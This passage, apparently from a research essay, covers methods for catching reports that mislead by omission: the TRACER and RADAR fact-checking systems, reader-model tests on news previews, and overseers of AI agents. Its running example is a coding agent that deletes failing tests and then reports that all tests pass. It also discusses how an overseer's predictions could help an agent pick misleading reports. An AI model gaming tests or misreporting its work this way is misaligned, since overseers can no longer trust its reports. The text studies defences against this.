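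A field for "other changes to the tests" would help, but to decide which changes to mention, the agent would need some idea of what the manager wants to know. It would be better to have a separate program run an untouched copy of the supplied tests and report the number of failures. That program would report 12 failures whether the agent deleted the tests, rewrote them, or did something nobody had thought of.

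Forms also help by making writers state the scope of a claim. Kekatos and colleagues give the example "unemployment is falling," which omits the period it covers and the data revision it relies on. A form with fields for both would leave readers less to guess. But none of the works they coded formally specifies how to turn a claim into checkable form, so someone still has to decide which fields each kind of claim needs. Choosing these fields is practical for test reports and drug trial reports, which people write in large numbers for similar purposes, but much less practical for a question like the grieving pet owner's.

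### Requiring all the relevant evidence

A company could require all the relevant evidence in each report instead of listing every field in advance. To enforce that rule, an overseer has to find relevant facts that a report leaves out.

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER to do this for political claims. They tested it on a collection of about 15,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. One of their examples is a politician's claim that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in 50 years, which shows that the government's policies are working. The unemployment figure is accurate. TRACER examines such a claim in four steps:

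1. It sorts the evidence into facts that the claim presents and facts that it leaves out, such as that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work.
2. It writes down the claim's implied message, here that the economy is doing well.
3. It lists assumptions that the message depends on, and asks whether the message would still hold if each one were false.
4. It looks for omitted facts that bear on the important assumptions, and reconsiders the verdict in light of them.

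The part-time jobs undermine the message, so TRACER labels the claim half-true. The claim also omits that hiring was strong in hotels and shops, but this doesn't undermine the message, so it doesn't affect the label.

Tang, Wang and Tung added TRACER to HiSS, an existing fact-checking method, and tested it on 2,000 claims, of which 406 were half-true. *Recall*, the share of half-truths the method found, rose from 37.9 to 66.8 percent, or from about 154 claims to about 271. *Precision*, the share of its half-true verdicts that were correct, rose from 53.7 to 55.3 percent. With TRACER, the method also wrongly called about 219 other claims half-true. Only 93 of the 2,000 claims were true, so at least 126 of those mistakes involved false claims. Calling a false claim half-true is too lenient but still warns the reader.

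The second step of this method includes a listener model, even though the method looks like a check on evidence. Tang, Wang and Tung define the implied message as the one the claim "is likely to convey to the reader," and they count an omitted fact as critical only if it affects that message. When they added just this step to HiSS, its F1 score for half-truths, which combines precision and recall, rose from 44.4 to 50.9. The full system reached 60.5. They didn't test the later steps without the implied message, and it is hard to see how they could have, since those steps check what the message depends on.

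Other researchers also refer to readers when they look for omissions. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) has a language model compare a news story with related coverage and suggest why the writer left something out. One sample answer in the model's instructions is "to prevent readers from thinking of the unreasonableness behind the overly high statistics." *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact as a sentence to improve misinformation detection, but an overseer could also attach such a sentence to a report.

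The researchers gave TRACER evidence that human fact-checkers had gathered, which an overseer may not have. In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR, a system that also works with evidence from an automatic search. A "Politician" builds the most persuasive case for a claim, a "Scientist" looks for what that case leaves out, and a judge decides. RADAR's F1 score for half-truths was 61.1 with the fact-checkers' evidence and 56.5 with the 20 passages that a search returned. A version without the debate scored 41.5 on the search results. On a different collection of claims, RADAR's score for half-truths was 23.8, so the method may not transfer well to other kinds of text.

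Looking harder for omissions also produces false alarms. RADAR's critic sometimes raises minor points about a true claim until the judge labels it half-true. In a test on 150 claims, the F1 score for true claims was 53.9 with one agent, 46.8 with two and 30.0 with three.

For the coding agent, the evidence would be the record of its work. The overseer infers that "All tests in the suite pass" conveys that the code works, and that this conclusion depends on the suite being the one the company supplied. It finds the deletions in the record and requires the agent to disclose them. If the manager had asked only about the nightly build, the overseer could accept the report as written, so what is relevant still depends on the listener.

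A company could avoid that judgment by requiring the agent to disclose everything it did, but the manager could still end up as badly misled as he was by the original sentence. Suppose the agent's record has 4,000 lines, one of which mentions the deletions, and the manager has time to read 100. If he picks lines at random, he has a 2.5 percent chance of seeing that one. He may also take the report's length as a sign that the agent is hiding nothing. Requiring the agent to put important facts first would help, but the overseer would again have to predict what is important to the manager.

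### A model of readers in general

In the last design, the overseer needs a listener model, but that model has no information about individuals. It predicts what an ordinary manager would conclude, without access to this manager's messages, history or opinions.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this on news previews, the headline and picture that people see before they click on a story. An AI model describes what a generic reader, not a particular person, would understand from the preview alone, and then from the whole article. The preview is misleading if the difference substantially changes how the event comes across.

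To check the coding agent's report, the overseer would simulate one manager who reads only the report and another who reads the full record of the agent's work. If the first were 90 percent confident that the code works and the second 5 percent, the overseer would flag the report. The second manager's judgment replaces a separate fact-check, but this works only if the record is complete and an ordinary manager could understand it.

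Li and colleagues built a set of 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, and tested several models on 1,000 of these:

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters, trained to compare the two readers | 88% | 16% |

The trained model catches the most misleading previews, but it may not be the best choice where they are rare. If 50 out of 1,000 previews were misleading, it would catch 44 of them and wrongly flag 152 others. The largest model would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag 38 others.

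Two commercial AI models labeled the previews, and Li and colleagues kept only those on which both models agreed. Three people checked the labels and found more than 94 percent of them correct. But removing the disputed cases probably made the test easier than real use, because readers are most likely to differ on those cases.

Missing background accounted for 67 percent of the misleading previews, so an overseer usually needs more than the text it is checking. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, supports this. AI models given only a claim and some context could often tell how readers would interpret the claim, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when it misled by omission. An overseer that saw the coding agent's report but not its record might correctly predict the manager's conclusion without realizing it was wrong.

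A model of ordinary readers will also raise a false alarm for the reviewer and miss the antacid customer who is afraid of aluminum. Developers might accept these errors in exchange for privacy. Without personal data, the overseer also can't help anyone find the users who never check what they read, which Collman's catch-22 depends on. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added very little to AI persuasion, so a model without it may be almost as useful for manipulating people in general.

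The deleted tests suggest that Yudkowsky's idea of an approved human model, too weak for manipulation, can't solve this, at least for this task. The prediction that lets an overseer block the report would also let an agent choose it. Developers would have to control how the model is used instead of how good it is. For example, they could keep its scores secret, allow only one verdict per report, and send blocked reports to a person instead of back to the agent.
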